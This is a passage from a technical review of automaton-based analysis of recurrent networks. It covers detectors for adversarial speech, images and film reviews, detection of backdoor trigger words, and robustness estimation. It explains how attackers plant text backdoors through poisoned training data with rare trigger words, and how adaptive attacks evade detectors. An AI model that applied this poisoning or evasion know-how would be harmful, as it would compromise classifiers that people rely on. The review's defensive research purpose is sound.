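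The number of states is a poor predictor of how well a grid works. The (6,10) grid has more than twice as many states as the (3,40) grid, yet its STSim result is 75.82%. Its intervals are four times as wide, which apparently matters more than its three extra directions.

The digit results are much steadier. The AUROC for the LSTM stays between 72.64% and 96.63% across all grids, both measures and all three attacks. The best grid for STSim is (3,80), with 96.63% for FGSM, 92.97% for BIM and 93.44% for DeepFool. Each image has 50 references instead of one, which may be why some overlap remains on fine grids. Du and colleagues also report a best figure of 96.63% for the GRU network.

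They also measured how much of the speech model various recordings covered. On the (3,10) grid, where STSim did best, 100 benign recordings visited 67.9% of the states known from training. Adding the 1,100 adversarial recordings raised this to 74.1%, while adding 1,100 slightly altered but non-adversarial recordings instead raised it to 74.5%. The adversarial recordings entered 0.0% of the nearby cells outside the training region, to one decimal place, so a monitor that flagged only unfamiliar states would probably have missed them. They went through familiar states, but not the ones their transcripts would lead one to expect.

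### AUROC is not accuracy

Du and colleagues write in their introduction that DeepStellar detects 89% of the adversarial samples for speech and 97% for images, and they call these figures accuracy in several places. The figures are the best AUROC values from the table. With 300 adversarial and 300 benign test recordings, an AUROC of 89.26% means that the detector correctly ranks about 80,300 of the 90,000 pairs of one adversarial and one benign recording. AUROC does not measure how many attacks the detector would catch, which depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept.

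If the similarities for benign and adversarial inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of benign recordings would catch about 54% of the adversarial ones. For the digits, with an AUROC of 96.63%, a threshold with the same false alarm rate would catch about 83%. These estimates are rough because the real distributions may look different, and Du and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

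### Shared seeds and a grid chosen by its result

The recordings are split into training and test sets by command, not by seed, so each of the 100 seeds appears in eight training recordings and three test recordings, with the same voice and original sentence. The classifier cannot memorise the seeds because it receives only one number per recording, but with a more flexible classifier this overlap would be a serious flaw. The overlap still limits how far we can generalise, because the 300 adversarial test recordings come from only 100 original recordings and three commands, which makes them much weaker evidence than 300 independent attacks. If those three commands happen to be easy to detect, the whole result is too high.

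Choosing the grid is a bigger problem. The 89.26% is the best of 26 results on the test recordings, and Du and colleagues describe no separate recordings for picking the grid, so the figure is probably partly luck. The next-best results, 85.40%, 85.25% and 85.19%, suggest that luck accounts for a few points at most. But an owner who had to choose a grid without testing it on attacks could easily pick one of the 13 combinations that perform at chance. Du and colleagues list the grid settings as a major threat to the validity of their results, and claim effectiveness only for carefully selected settings.

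The benign recordings may also have been unusually clean. Du and colleagues define benign speech samples as those with a word error rate of zero, meaning that the transcript has no wrong, missing or extra words. Real users mumble and speak in noisy rooms. If DeepSpeech gets half the words of a harmless recording wrong, the text-to-speech program will read out the wrong words, and the trace of this reference may well differ from that of the recording. We don't know how often this would cause a false alarm. Du and colleagues had made 10,000 slightly altered recordings for another experiment but left them out of the detection test.

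That other experiment comes closest to answering the question. Altered recordings overlapped less with their originals when their transcripts had changed more. The rank correlation was strongest on the (6,10) grid, at −0.54 for STSim, although that grid was only middling for detection. A grid that tracks changes from the original is evidently not the best one for comparing a human voice with a synthetic reference. For digits, Du and colleagues report that harmless variants overlapped significantly more with their originals than adversarial images did. However, they report Mann–Whitney $U$ values between 182 and 311 million, and the maximum for the two groups of 10,000 images they describe is 100 million, so either the groups were larger or the figures are wrong.

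### Could the length of the recordings give the attacks away?

Differences in length between recordings and their references might also explain the speech result. This is an inference from the design, and Du and colleagues did not test it. The attack replaces a recording's transcript with a command, which is usually short, but leaves the recording's length unchanged. The reference is a synthetic voice reading only the command, so an adversarial recording may last much longer than its reference. A benign recording and its reference contain the same words, so they should last about equally long.

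This alone can lower the Jaccard index. Common Voice recordings used in an earlier study of the same attack last four seconds on average. Suppose such a recording visits 80 different states and a 1.5-second reference visits 30. Even if the recording visits all 30 of those states, STSim can be no higher than 30/80, or 0.375. A benign recording and its reference, with 80 states each, could reach 1. The detector would then be measuring a mismatch in duration, and the hidden states would add little information beyond the lengths of the recordings.

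The effect would be weaker on coarse grids, where long recordings keep returning to the same states. It also can't explain the digit results, because MNIST images are all the same size and so produce traces of the same length. Two checks would show whether it explains the speech results. The first is to score the same recordings by the ratio of their duration to that of the reference, and see how close this comes to 89%. The second is to repeat the attack with target sentences as long as the originals. An attacker could choose such targets anyway, at least when any wrong transcript would do.

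### A rival detector from the year before

Du and colleagues did not compare their detector with any other. For the digits, they could have used a baseline that flags an input when the network gives its own answer a low probability. They mention this method among related work and note that it could be used on recurrent networks that perform classification, as the digit networks do.

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Yang, Li and colleagues had already proposed a detector for speech that needs no access to hidden states. They transcribe the whole recording and then its first part alone, and compare the second transcript with the beginning of the first. For ordinary speech the two should agree, because cutting off the end of a sentence seldom changes how its beginning sounds. An attacker tunes the noise to produce a command from the complete recording,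 so the first part alone may give quite different words. The detector treats a recording as more suspicious the more the transcripts disagree.

Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.6% on Common Voice and 93.0% on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings from audiobooks. The Common Voice figure is four points higher than DeepStellar's best, but the recordings and target texts differ, so the gap is weak evidence that their method detects attacks better. Their method is simpler because it takes one extra transcription and requires no grid, text-to-speech program or profiling of 193,284 recordings. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), later researchers evaded it with an attack designed with the detector in mind. Du and colleagues did not test DeepStellar against this kind of attack.

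*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed another detector for altered speech. Du and colleagues nevertheless describe their tool as the first, as far as they know, designed specifically to detect adversarial samples for recurrent networks with sequential output. That claim may hold for detectors that use the networks' internal states, but not for detectors of adversarial speech in general.

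### A later experiment with the same kind of grid

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, rebuilt DeepStellar's grid and compared it with k-means. They asked the related question of whether an input's abstract trace can predict if the network will get that input wrong. They did not rerun the detector with its references and overlaps, so their study is not a replication.

They trained networks with 64 hidden units on MNIST and on one-second recordings of eight commands, such as "stop" and "left". They tested on images they had randomly rotated or zoomed and recordings whose speed, pitch or noise they had randomly changed, not on adversarial inputs. From each abstract trace they computed six features, including the number of transitions unseen in training, the probability of the trace under the chain, and, among training inputs that ended in the same abstract state, the share that received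 the same label. They then trained a decision tree on the network's known errors to predict new ones.

| Data and network | AUROC with grid | AUROC with k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Digits, Elman | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Digits, GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Commands, LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Commands, GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A DeepStellar-type grid thus gave useful information about errors on networks and data that Du and colleagues had not used, but k-means did better every time. A better-chosen grid might have narrowed the gap. Golshanrad and Faghih selected the settings of both methods by quality scores of their own design, and the resulting grids ranged from 7 visited states for the digit GRU to 187,660 for the command LSTM. All 13 grids that Du and colleagues tried on their digit GRU had at least 28 visited states. With only seven states for ten digits, Golshanrad and Faghih's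 grid had to put some digits in the same state, and the most common label in each state accounted for just 19% of the inputs that ended there. K-means, with 25 clusters, reached 97% on the same network.

The decision tree relied mostly on the final state of a trace. The label share in that state accounted for 78% of the information the tree used, and the number of matching training inputs there for another 13%. New transitions contributed 5% and the probability of the whole trace 0.6%. These percentages can understate a feature that overlaps with others, and the test used random rotations rather than attacks. Still, the chain's probabilities, which DeepStellar's detector ignores, and most of the path before the final state were of little use here.

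## A probabilistic automaton for altered film reviews

DeepStellar's detector compares traces with one another and does not use the probabilities in its Markov chain. Dong and colleagues built a detector for film reviews that uses such probabilities. They extract a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) from the network, with the labels "positive" and "negative" as final states, and calculate how likely a review is to end in each. The detector flags a review as possibly altered if the automaton gives the network's label little more probability than the other label.

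They tested the detector on two collections. RTMR consists of 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes website. They also used part of IMDB, a collection of 50,000 longer reviews. They trained an LSTM and a GRU network on each.

### From a review to a labelled trace

Dong and colleagues remove stop words, very common words such as "a" and "to". They then run the training reviews through the network and group the hidden states with k-means. They preferred k-means to a grid partly because Hou and Zhou had reported that hidden states naturally form clusters. The abstract trace of a review consists of a start symbol *s*, one cluster for each remaining word, and the review's label, P or N.

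After cleaning, the review that praised a film as an amuse-bouche becomes "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, its abstract trace is *s*, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P. The network moves from cluster 1 to cluster 0 at the word "fine" and stays there. The original review began with "not", which the cleaning removed. If the cleaning always removes "not", the network receives the same input for "not good" and "good", and the detector can't change that.

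*Analyzing Recurrent Neural Network by Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a first draft of the same work, instead paired each cluster with the label the network would give at that step. Adding the label only at the end keeps the automaton's alphabet to $K + 3$ symbols for $K$ clusters and two labels, however many words the reviews contain.

### The prefix tree

The next step is to arrange the abstract traces in a frequency prefix tree. Each node of the tree stands for one possible beginning of a trace and stores the number of traces that begin that way. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with 100 short traces over the symbols *a* and *b*:

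| Trace | Number |
|---|---|
| aa | 50 |
| ab | 20 |
| aba | 10 |
| b | 10 |
| bba | 6 |
| bbb | 4 |

Eighty of these traces begin with *a*, and 50 of the 80 continue with another *a*. The probability of moving from node *a* to node *aa* is therefore 50/80, or 0.625. The other 30 continue with *b*, so the probability of moving from *a* to *ab* is 0.375. Of these 30, 10 continue with *a* and 20 end. The algorithm assigns the remaining probability, 2/3, to a loop from *ab* back to itself.

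The tree is already a PFA, but a poor one, because it records the training traces exactly without generalising beyond them and can have nearly as many nodes as the training reviews have words. A Markov chain over clusters is at the other extreme, because it treats all prefixes that end in the same cluster as one state. Dong and colleagues want a model between the two, so they merge only nodes with similar continuations.

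### Merging nodes with similar futures

They do this with AAlergia, an algorithm that Mao, Chen and colleagues published in 2011 for learning probabilistic models of software and other systems. It works through the tree from short prefixes to long ones:

1. Make the root the first state of the automaton.
2. Take the next node and compare it with each existing state.
3. If it is compatible with one of them, merge it into that state. If not, make it a new state.
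4. When no nodes are left, divide the counts by their totals to get the transition probabilities.

Two nodes $n$ and $n'$ are compatible if they end in the same symbol and every continuation $\pi$ has a similar probability from both:

$$|P(n, \pi) - P(n', \pi)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\varepsilon \log F(n)}{F(n)}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\varepsilon \log F(n')}{F(n')}}$$

Here $F(n)$ is the number of traces that pass through $n$. The right-hand side generally shrinks as the counts grow, because large samples should differ less by chance. The analyst sets $\varepsilon$. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) explains that a larger $\varepsilon$ merges more nodes and gives a smaller automaton.

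In the example, *ab* and *bb* both end in *b*. After *ab*, the next symbol is *a* with probability 1/3 and *b* with probability 0. After *bb*, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The larger difference is 0.4, for *b*. With counts of 30 and 10, the limit on the right-hand side is almost exactly $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.2 and the nodes stay separate. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit is 2 and the nodes are compatible.

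Suppose AAlergia merges *bb* into *ab*. It redirects the transition that led to *bb* to *ab*, and adds the counts of everything after *bb* to the matching nodes after *ab*. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) calls this step folding. The merged state has a count of 40, of which 16 traces continue with *a*, 4 continue with *b* and 20 end, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

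Because the nodes are prefixes, a single cluster can become several automaton states. For example, reviews that pass from cluster 1 into cluster 0 might nearly always turn out positive, while reviews that begin in cluster 0 might do so only half the time. A Markov chain averages the two groups because it has one state for cluster 0, whereas AAlergia can keep a separate state for each group.

How often this happens depends on $\varepsilon$, which Dong and colleagues set to a very permissive 64. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, and the term for any node with 2 to 3,000 visits exceeds 1 by itself, so such a node will merge with any state that ends in the same cluster. A node with exactly one visit is an exception because log 1 is 0, so its term adds nothing to the limit. When it is compared with a state that has 100,000 visits, the limit is only about 0.21, and the node may well become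 a separate state.

### Raising the number of clusters

Dong and colleagues start with a small $K$, extract an automaton and measure its fidelity. If the fidelity is below the user's target, they add one cluster and repeat, up to a maximum. A target of 90% therefore gives a smaller automaton than a target of 99%.

The automata stayed small on RTMR, with 5 states at $K = 2$ and 48 at $K = 10$, but on IMDB they grew from 5 states to 1,505, far too many for a person to read. Adding clusters didn't always improve fidelity on IMDB. Dong and colleagues suspect that AAlergia failed to find a concise model because the network was too complicated.

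*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) states that AAlergia has been proven to converge to the true model if it receives enough traces. The proof assumes that a finite probabilistic model produced the traces, which nobody has shown for a network that processes film reviews. The merging test may also be partly responsible. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes a possible weakness in Alergia, which AAlergia is based on, that stops states from merging and leaves the automaton larger than it should be. A later test is meant to avoid this by evaluating each merge as a whole.

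The 2019 draft penalized such growth by scoring each automaton as its fidelity minus 0.1 times the natural logarithm of its number of states. By that measure, going from 46 states to 1,505 would be worthwhile only if it raised fidelity by 35 percentage points.

### Fidelity compared with two DFA methods

Dong and colleagues compared their PFAs with DFAs extracted by two other methods. Hou and Zhou's method turns each cluster of hidden states directly into a DFA state. On the film reviews, its average fidelity was below 60%, while the PFAs had more than 90%. The L\* extraction of Weiss and colleagues timed out on the film reviews.

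The experiments in the draft show why L\* failed. A set of 400 IMDB reviews contained 11,173 different words, and L\* became impractical with an alphabet of more than about 600 symbols. Dong and colleagues therefore gave it at most 100 reviews of no more than 20 words each, with a one-hour time limit. As they added reviews, the resulting DFA's accuracy fell to slightly above 50%, although the network classified all 100 reviews correctly.

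L\* did better on regular languages. For GRU networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, its DFAs classified 98% of the strings correctly on average, compared with 92% for the PFAs and 81% for Hou and Zhou's DFAs. The probabilistic method is an improvement for large vocabularies and noisy data, but not for languages with exact rules.

The fidelity comparison also gives the PFA an advantage. Its symbols are clusters of the network's hidden states, so the network has to process a review before the PFA can. The last symbol is a rounded version of the hidden state that determines the network's answer. This makes 90% fidelity much easier to reach than it is for a DFA from L\*, whose only input is the words.

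### The detection score

To score a review $x$, Dong and colleagues take the label $y$ that the network gave it and use the automaton to calculate

$$T(x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x, \bar{y})}$$

$P(x, y)$ is the probability of reaching the label $y$, and $P(x, \bar{y})$ is the total probability of reaching any other label. The detector calculates both by probabilistic model checking, a standard technique for finding how likely a system is to reach a given state. In one example, the automaton gives the network's label a probability of 0.8463 and the other label 0.1537, so their ratio $T(x)$ is about 5.5. The detector flags a text if $T(x)$ is below a threshold.

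The reasoning is that someone who alters a review usually stops as soon as the network changes its label. The altered review should therefore lie just across the boundary between the two labels, so the automaton should give both labels similar probabilities, producing a score close to 1. An ordinary positive review should pass through states from which nearly all training reviews ended as positive, which gives a high score.

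With two labels, a score below 1 means that the automaton favours the label the network did not predict, so the two disagree on that review. Unlike the disagreement check used for regular languages, $T(x)$ also ranks the reviews on which the network and automaton agree.

An automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so the score depends only on the network's label and the state the automaton reaches after the last word. Two reviews that end in the same state with the same label get the same score, even if one took a common path and the other took one that is rare in the training data, so the detector doesn't measure how unusual a trace is. The earlier part of the trace affects the score only if AAlergia has split a cluster according to what came before.

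### Results against TextBugger

Dong and colleagues altered the test reviews with TextBugger, an attack that finds the words that most influence the network's answer and changes them. It can replace a word with a synonym or misspell it in a way that readers will hardly notice, such as "Unf0rtunately" with a zero for the "o". Its developers report in *TextBugger* (2018) that it deceived commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

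For each collection, Dong and colleagues scored 1,000 benign and 1,000 altered reviews. The table gives the AUROC in percent and the size of the automaton, which they report once per collection.

| Clusters | States, RTMR | LSTM, RTMR | GRU, RTMR | States, IMDB | LSTM, IMDB | GRU, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 57.45 | 67.94 | 5 | 76.70 | 70.14 |
| 4 | 11 | 81.01 | 78.00 | 46 | 87.71 | 87.56 |
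| 6 | 18 | 83.28 | 81.83 | 46 | 89.49 | 91.63 |
| 8 | 12 | 84.53 | 84.09 | 567 | 92.74 | 93.23 |
| 10 | 48 | 84.79 | 84.59 | 1,505 | 91.73 | 92.28 |

With two clusters, the detector is weak, and for the RTMR LSTM it is little better than guessing. The five states are the start, the two clusters and the two labels, so a review can end in only two states. Since the network has two possible labels, the 2,000 reviews can receive at most four different scores. With four clusters, the AUROC is at least 78%.

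From there on, the choice of $K$ matters much less than the choice of grid did for DeepStellar, where half of the speech results were at chance. The detector's main practical advantage is that someone who picked any $K$ from 4 to 10 without testing it on attacks would lose at most seven points against the best setting. The detector also needs labelled attacks only to set the threshold, and the owner could avoid even that by choosing a threshold that flags a tolerable share of ordinary reviews.

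The large automata added very little. On IMDB, 46 states at $K = 6$ gave 91.63% for the GRU network, and 1,505 states at $K = 10$ gave 92.28%. On RTMR, the automaton at $K = 8$ had 12 states, one more than the minimum of 11 for eight clusters, two labels and a start state. Hardly any cluster can have been split by history, so this automaton is almost a plain Markov chain over clusters, yet its AUROC is within half a point of the 48-state automaton's. Golshanrad and Faghih's decision tree relied mostly on the final abstract state, which also suggests that history adds little.

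Dong and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85 for RTMR and 0.93 for IMDB. Each average covers the two networks at the best $K$ only. If the scores of benign and altered reviews were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of benign reviews would catch about 42% of the altered RTMR reviews and 67% of the altered IMDB reviews.

Dong and colleagues list a test set of 933 IMDB reviews but report 1,000 benign test reviews, and they don't explain the difference. Some reviews may have come from the training data or been used twice. If some came from the training data, the automaton's counts already included their traces, which could raise the result slightly.

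They also found that the AUROC did not clearly track the automaton's fidelity, and left explaining this to future work. Part of the reason is probably that two automata can assign the same labels, and so have the same fidelity, but rank the reviews very differently. Because the procedure for raising $K$ stops at a fidelity target, it may stop at an automaton that imitates the network well but detects attacks poorly.

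### The network's own confidence as a rival

A classifier's last layer turns its final hidden state into a probability for each label, called the softmax probability. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen label, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ has the same form as $T(x)$ for two labels. Ranking reviews by this ratio is the same as ranking them by $p$, which the network already calculates without clusters or an automaton. Dong and colleagues don't report a comparison between $T(x)$ and this ratio.

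This is the most serious gap in the evaluation. The score $T(x)$ depends on the cluster of the last hidden state and sometimes on a little history, while $p$ depends on the last hidden state itself. The automaton could therefore be producing a coarse copy of the network's confidence. The rise in AUROC from two clusters to eight fits this explanation, since a finer partition would copy the confidence more closely. AUROC could also rise because the automaton adds information, so only a direct comparison on the same reviews can show which explanation is right.

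Results from other networks suggest that confidence would be a strong alternative to the automaton. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested several detectors on BERT, a transformer network that reads all the words together instead of carrying a hidden state from word to word. Against TextBugger, softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 90.5% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and 89.8% on longer reviews from Yelp. It usually did better than two more elaborate detectors in the same experiment. We can't compare these figures directly with Dong and colleagues' 85% and 93%, because the networks and reviews differ.

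### Attacks that don't stop at the boundary

The automaton score and softmax confidence both rely on attacks stopping near the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the detectors recognise texts near the boundary rather than attacks themselves. They changed the attacks to keep searching until the network gives the wrong label a high probability, at least 0.9 for film reviews. In one example, the network has to classify a news item about a "Video Game Awards Show" by topic. Replacing "Video" with "tv" gave the wrong topic a probability of 57%, while replacing "Game" with "play" instead gave it 90%.

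Going further made the attack only slightly harder. With TextFooler, an attack similar to TextBugger, the success rate on SST-2 fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%, and the average number of queries to the network rose from 95 to 108. Human raters found that the texts kept their meaning about as well as before.

For softmax confidence on SST-2, the AUROC against TextBugger fell from 90.5% to 83.0%. The share of attacks caught at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary texts fell more sharply, from 72.3% to 34.8%. The Yelp results barely changed. Nobody appears to have run this test on the automaton detector. If the final hidden state of an altered review lies deep inside a cluster whose training reviews were nearly all positive, its score will be high and the detector will miss it.

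Later work by the same lead author offers some evidence on how close TextBugger's texts are to the boundary. In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced up to four random words in altered texts with synonyms. The network returned to the correct label for 88% of the new versions of TextBugger texts, compared with 57% for TextFooler and 71% for an attack that translates a text into another language and back. The assumption behind $T(x)$ therefore seems to suit TextBugger, the only attack in the detection test, better than the others.

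### Ordinary mistakes

Networks also misclassify unaltered reviews, often because a review is mixed or ironic. Many of these reviews should also lie near the boundary and get low scores. The test's benign set probably contained few of them, because each altered review corresponded to a benign one, and an attack makes sense only on a review that the network classifies correctly.

Harmless sentences that the network misclassifies would be common in use. The two networks that Dong and colleagues trained on RTMR in 2022 misclassified 20% and 22% of the test sentences. If the detector flagged half of the second network's mistakes, it would raise an alarm on about 11% of all harmless sentences for this reason alone. These alarms would be useful for avoiding wrong labels, but anyone using them to look for attackers would find mostly innocent people.

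In the 2022 work, Dong and colleagues set the threshold of a new detector using ordinary mistakes in place of attacks. This worked reasonably well, which suggests that a detector of uncertainty responds similarly to the two kinds of error.

The opposite problem arises when the attack changes what a text means. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel altered SST-2 sentences. For BAE, an attack that replaces words with suggestions from a language model, 60% of the sentences that their detector missed had changed sentiment. In one, the attack had replaced "bright sheen" with "bad sheen". The network's new answer was right in such cases, so a detector should not flag them. Dong and colleagues report no such check for their altered reviews, so some of the apparent misses may be correct decisions.

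### Later detectors of altered text

Dong and colleagues describe their method as the first systematic approach to detecting adversarial texts, as far as they know. DISP, a detector that trains a BERT network to recognise altered words, had appeared in 2019. Later researchers have mostly compared their methods with DISP and similar detectors, and not with the automaton:

- *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) proposes a detector that substitutes words at random and takes a vote among the resulting answers. Its rivals in the tests are DISP and FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones and watches for a drop in the network's confidence.
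- *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) estimates how densely the training texts surround a new text in the network's internal representation. On IMDB with BERT, this detector had an AUROC of 97.7% against TextFooler, compared with 85.1% for FGWS.
- Yin and colleagues combine two measures of the network's uncertainty and compare them with softmax confidence, FGWS, the density method and two others.

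The density method's figure is higher than the automaton detector's 93% on IMDB, but success on BERT may not carry over to recurrent networks. Yin and colleagues also ran a small test on a bidirectional LSTM, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. Against TextFooler, the density method scored only 15.6%, while FGWS scored 86.2% and Yin and colleagues' own detector scored 93.7%. They did not include softmax confidence in this test.

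The closest thing to a comparison on the same data comes from the 2022 detector by Dong and colleagues, which runs each text through an LSTM and a convolutional network and flags it if their labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart. They compared this only with checking whether the labels differ, and wrote that no existing tool for detecting adversarial texts was available. For TextBugger attacks on the LSTM, the detector caught 79% of the altered RTMR texts and 93% of the altered IMDB texts. Of the texts it flagged, 25% in RTMR and 17% in IMDB were normal, which means it flagged about 26% and 19% of all normal texts.

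If the scores were normally distributed, the automaton detector's best LSTM results would correspond to catching about 79% of altered reviews on RTMR and 88% on IMDB at the same false alarm rates. The conversion is rough and the networks differed, but the comparison provides no evidence that the automaton detects more than a second network would.

Dong and colleagues also tested the two-network detector against an attacker who knows about it, but the automaton detector has not been tested this way. They changed TextBugger to also try to bring the two networks' probabilities closer together. The attack then succeeded on 28% of RTMR texts and 6.5% of IMDB texts, compared with 78% and 97% against an undefended LSTM. A similar attack on the automaton detector would have to raise $T(x)$ while changing the network's label. $T(x)$ depends only on the final state and the label, so the attacker could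 try word changes until the review ended in a state with a high score.

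## Finding backdoor trigger words and estimating the robustness of inputs

TextBugger searches a trained network for weak points. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can instead create a weak point, called a backdoor. The network then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. *Text Backdoor Detection Using an Interpretable RNN Abstract Model* (Fan, Si and colleagues, 2021) uses an automaton to find trigger words in text classifiers. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a related model to estimate how easily a change of wording could alter a network's answer.

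### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe three steps:

1. Choose a trigger, typically something rare in ordinary text. Attackers have used meaningless words such as "cf" and "mn".
2. Insert the trigger into some of the training examples and change their labels to the target label.
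3. Train the network on these poisoned examples together with the clean ones.

Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} L(f(x), y) + \sum_{(x^*,t) \in D_p} L(f(x^*), t)$$

$L$ measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. $D_c$ contains the clean examples with their correct labels $y$, and $D_p$ contains the poisoned examples with the attacker's label $t$. The first sum keeps the network accurate on clean inputs, and the second trains it to output $t$ when the trigger is present.

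An owner who tests the network only on clean text may not notice a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2 that lowered accuracy on clean sentences by only 2.3 points, to 76.7%, and succeeded on 93.1% of the poisoned sentences.

Backdoors are hard to detect with a monitor that compares an input's path with normal paths. If the owner builds the monitor's model from the poisoned training data, the counts already include the transitions that the trigger causes. The film-review score $T(x)$ would probably fail too, because training on poisoned data should push triggered reviews well away from the boundary between the labels. However, the same trigger has to work on many inputs, unlike an adversarial change, which is tailored to one, so a defender has something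 fixed to look for.

### From an automaton to a trigger word

Fan and colleagues give two reasons why existing defences against image backdoors do not transfer easily to recurrent text classifiers. First, a layer of a recurrent network does not represent features in the same way for every input, so a defender cannot match a trigger to particular activations. Second, text is discrete, so a defender cannot search for a trigger by adjusting words gradually, as they could with pixels.

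They therefore start by explaining the network's decisions with a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). An NFA allows several next states for the same state and symbol, so it can keep conflicting transitions that a DFA would have to discard. They want a model that is simpler to analyse than the network but preserves its logic.

According to Sheng and colleagues, Fan and colleagues derive the model from the hidden states and use it to measure each word's importance from its position. They also calculate two scores, existence influence and deletion influence, whose names suggest that they measure the effects of a word's presence and removal. For example, if a network gave "a tedious cf film" a 98% probability of being positive but "a tedious film" only 4%, deleting "cf" would lower the probability by 94 percentage points. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural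 Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (2023) proposes a similar influence score for each word, based on an automaton with numerical weights.

High influence alone does not identify a trigger, because "tedious" should strongly influence a review classifier as well. The test that Sheng and colleagues describe inserts the suspected word into a set of clean sentences and measures the average change in the predicted probability. It then does the same with similar words. If $\Delta(w)$ is the average change for the suspected word and $\Delta_{\text{sim}}(w)$ the average change for similar words, the method flags $w$ when

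$$\Delta(w) - \Delta_{\text{sim}}(w) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose "superb" raises the probability of a positive label by 0.35 and similar words raise it by 0.33. The difference of 0.02 is unremarkable. If "cf" raises it by 0.90 and similar words by 0.02, the difference is 0.88, and "cf" is probably a trigger.

This last test uses only the network's outputs. The automaton presumably helps to choose which words to test, which saves time if there are many candidates. The defender can only suspect a word that appears in some sentence, so they need at least one input that contains the trigger, as well as some clean sentences.

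### How strong is the evidence?

In their abstract, Fan and colleagues report experiments on four benchmark datasets. They claim that their method effectively detected backdoors and that its explanations were better than those of state-of-the-art approaches, but they do not claim that it detected backdoors better than other methods. The abstract does not name the datasets or the competing methods, and it gives no detection or false alarm rates. It therefore supports the idea that an automaton can help to find triggers, but gives no basis for estimating how often it does.

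According to Sheng and colleagues, the attack targeted LSTM and GRU classifiers and was sentence-level, so the trigger was a sentence or a way of phrasing one. This could be a problem for a test that inserts one word at a time, because a network that has learned to react to a whole sentence may hardly react to any single word from it. Their survey also includes a result for another word-based defence, which removes words that make a text less fluent. It reduced the success rate of an inserted-sentence attack on a bidirectional LSTM only from 99.5% to 77.2%.

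Some backdoors have no trigger words, so a list of suspicious words would not expose them. In the SST-2 attack that succeeded on 93.1% of poisoned sentences, the trigger was a particular sentence structure. *CLIBE* (2024) includes examples of backdoors triggered by a style of writing or by how predictable a text is.

Other methods look for trigger words without an automaton. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) scores words using the LSTM's hidden states and the words' frequencies. Running this method and the automaton method on the same poisoned networks would show whether the automaton helps find triggers. Piccolo, a 2022 method described by Sheng and colleagues, converts a text classifier into a form in which a defender can search for triggers by gradual adjustment. This largely avoids the problem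 that words are discrete, and the defender does not need to have seen a triggered input.

Xie and Yang Liu, who worked on the trigger detector, also co-wrote *RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which traces a network's decisions back to its training data. For each abstract state and word, its model lists the training examples in which the network read that word in that state. The paper gives locating a backdoor as one use. If a trigger caused a wrong answer, the list for the trigger word should consist mostly of poisoned examples, which the owner could then remove. This requires the training data, which someone who downloaded a finished network may not have.

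### What Marble measures

Marble estimates how easily someone could alter an input to make a network err, but it does not detect whether someone has already done so. Its lead author, Du, also led the work on DeepStellar. Du and colleagues suggest running Marble alongside a network so that a system can switch to a backup when the network's answer is not robust.

They define the robustness of a word in a text as the probability that the network's output immediately after that word stays the same when a random substitute replaces it. Let $h$ be the hidden state before the word $x$, $o(h,x)$ the output after it, and $\mu(x,x')$ the probability of choosing $x'$ as the substitute. Then

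$$\gamma(h,x) = \sum_{x' :\, o(h,x') = o(h,x)} \mu(x,x')$$

In one example, a network reads "I really like that movie", and "that" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability. The output is positive after "that" or "this" but negative after "the". Two of the three choices leave the output unchanged, so the robustness is 2/3.

Measuring this for every new input could require many trial substitutions. Marble does most of the computation beforehand on the training data and stores the results in a Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities depend on both the input and the current state. To limit the number of inputs, Du and colleagues sort words into 3,572 groups of synonyms. They treat two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their word vectors, which measures how closely the vectors' directions match, exceeds 0.75. For each abstract state and synonym group,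 Marble stores the average probability of each output after a substitution. To score a word in a new text, it looks up the entry for the current abstract state and the word's group.

### Splitting states that mix robust and fragile behaviour

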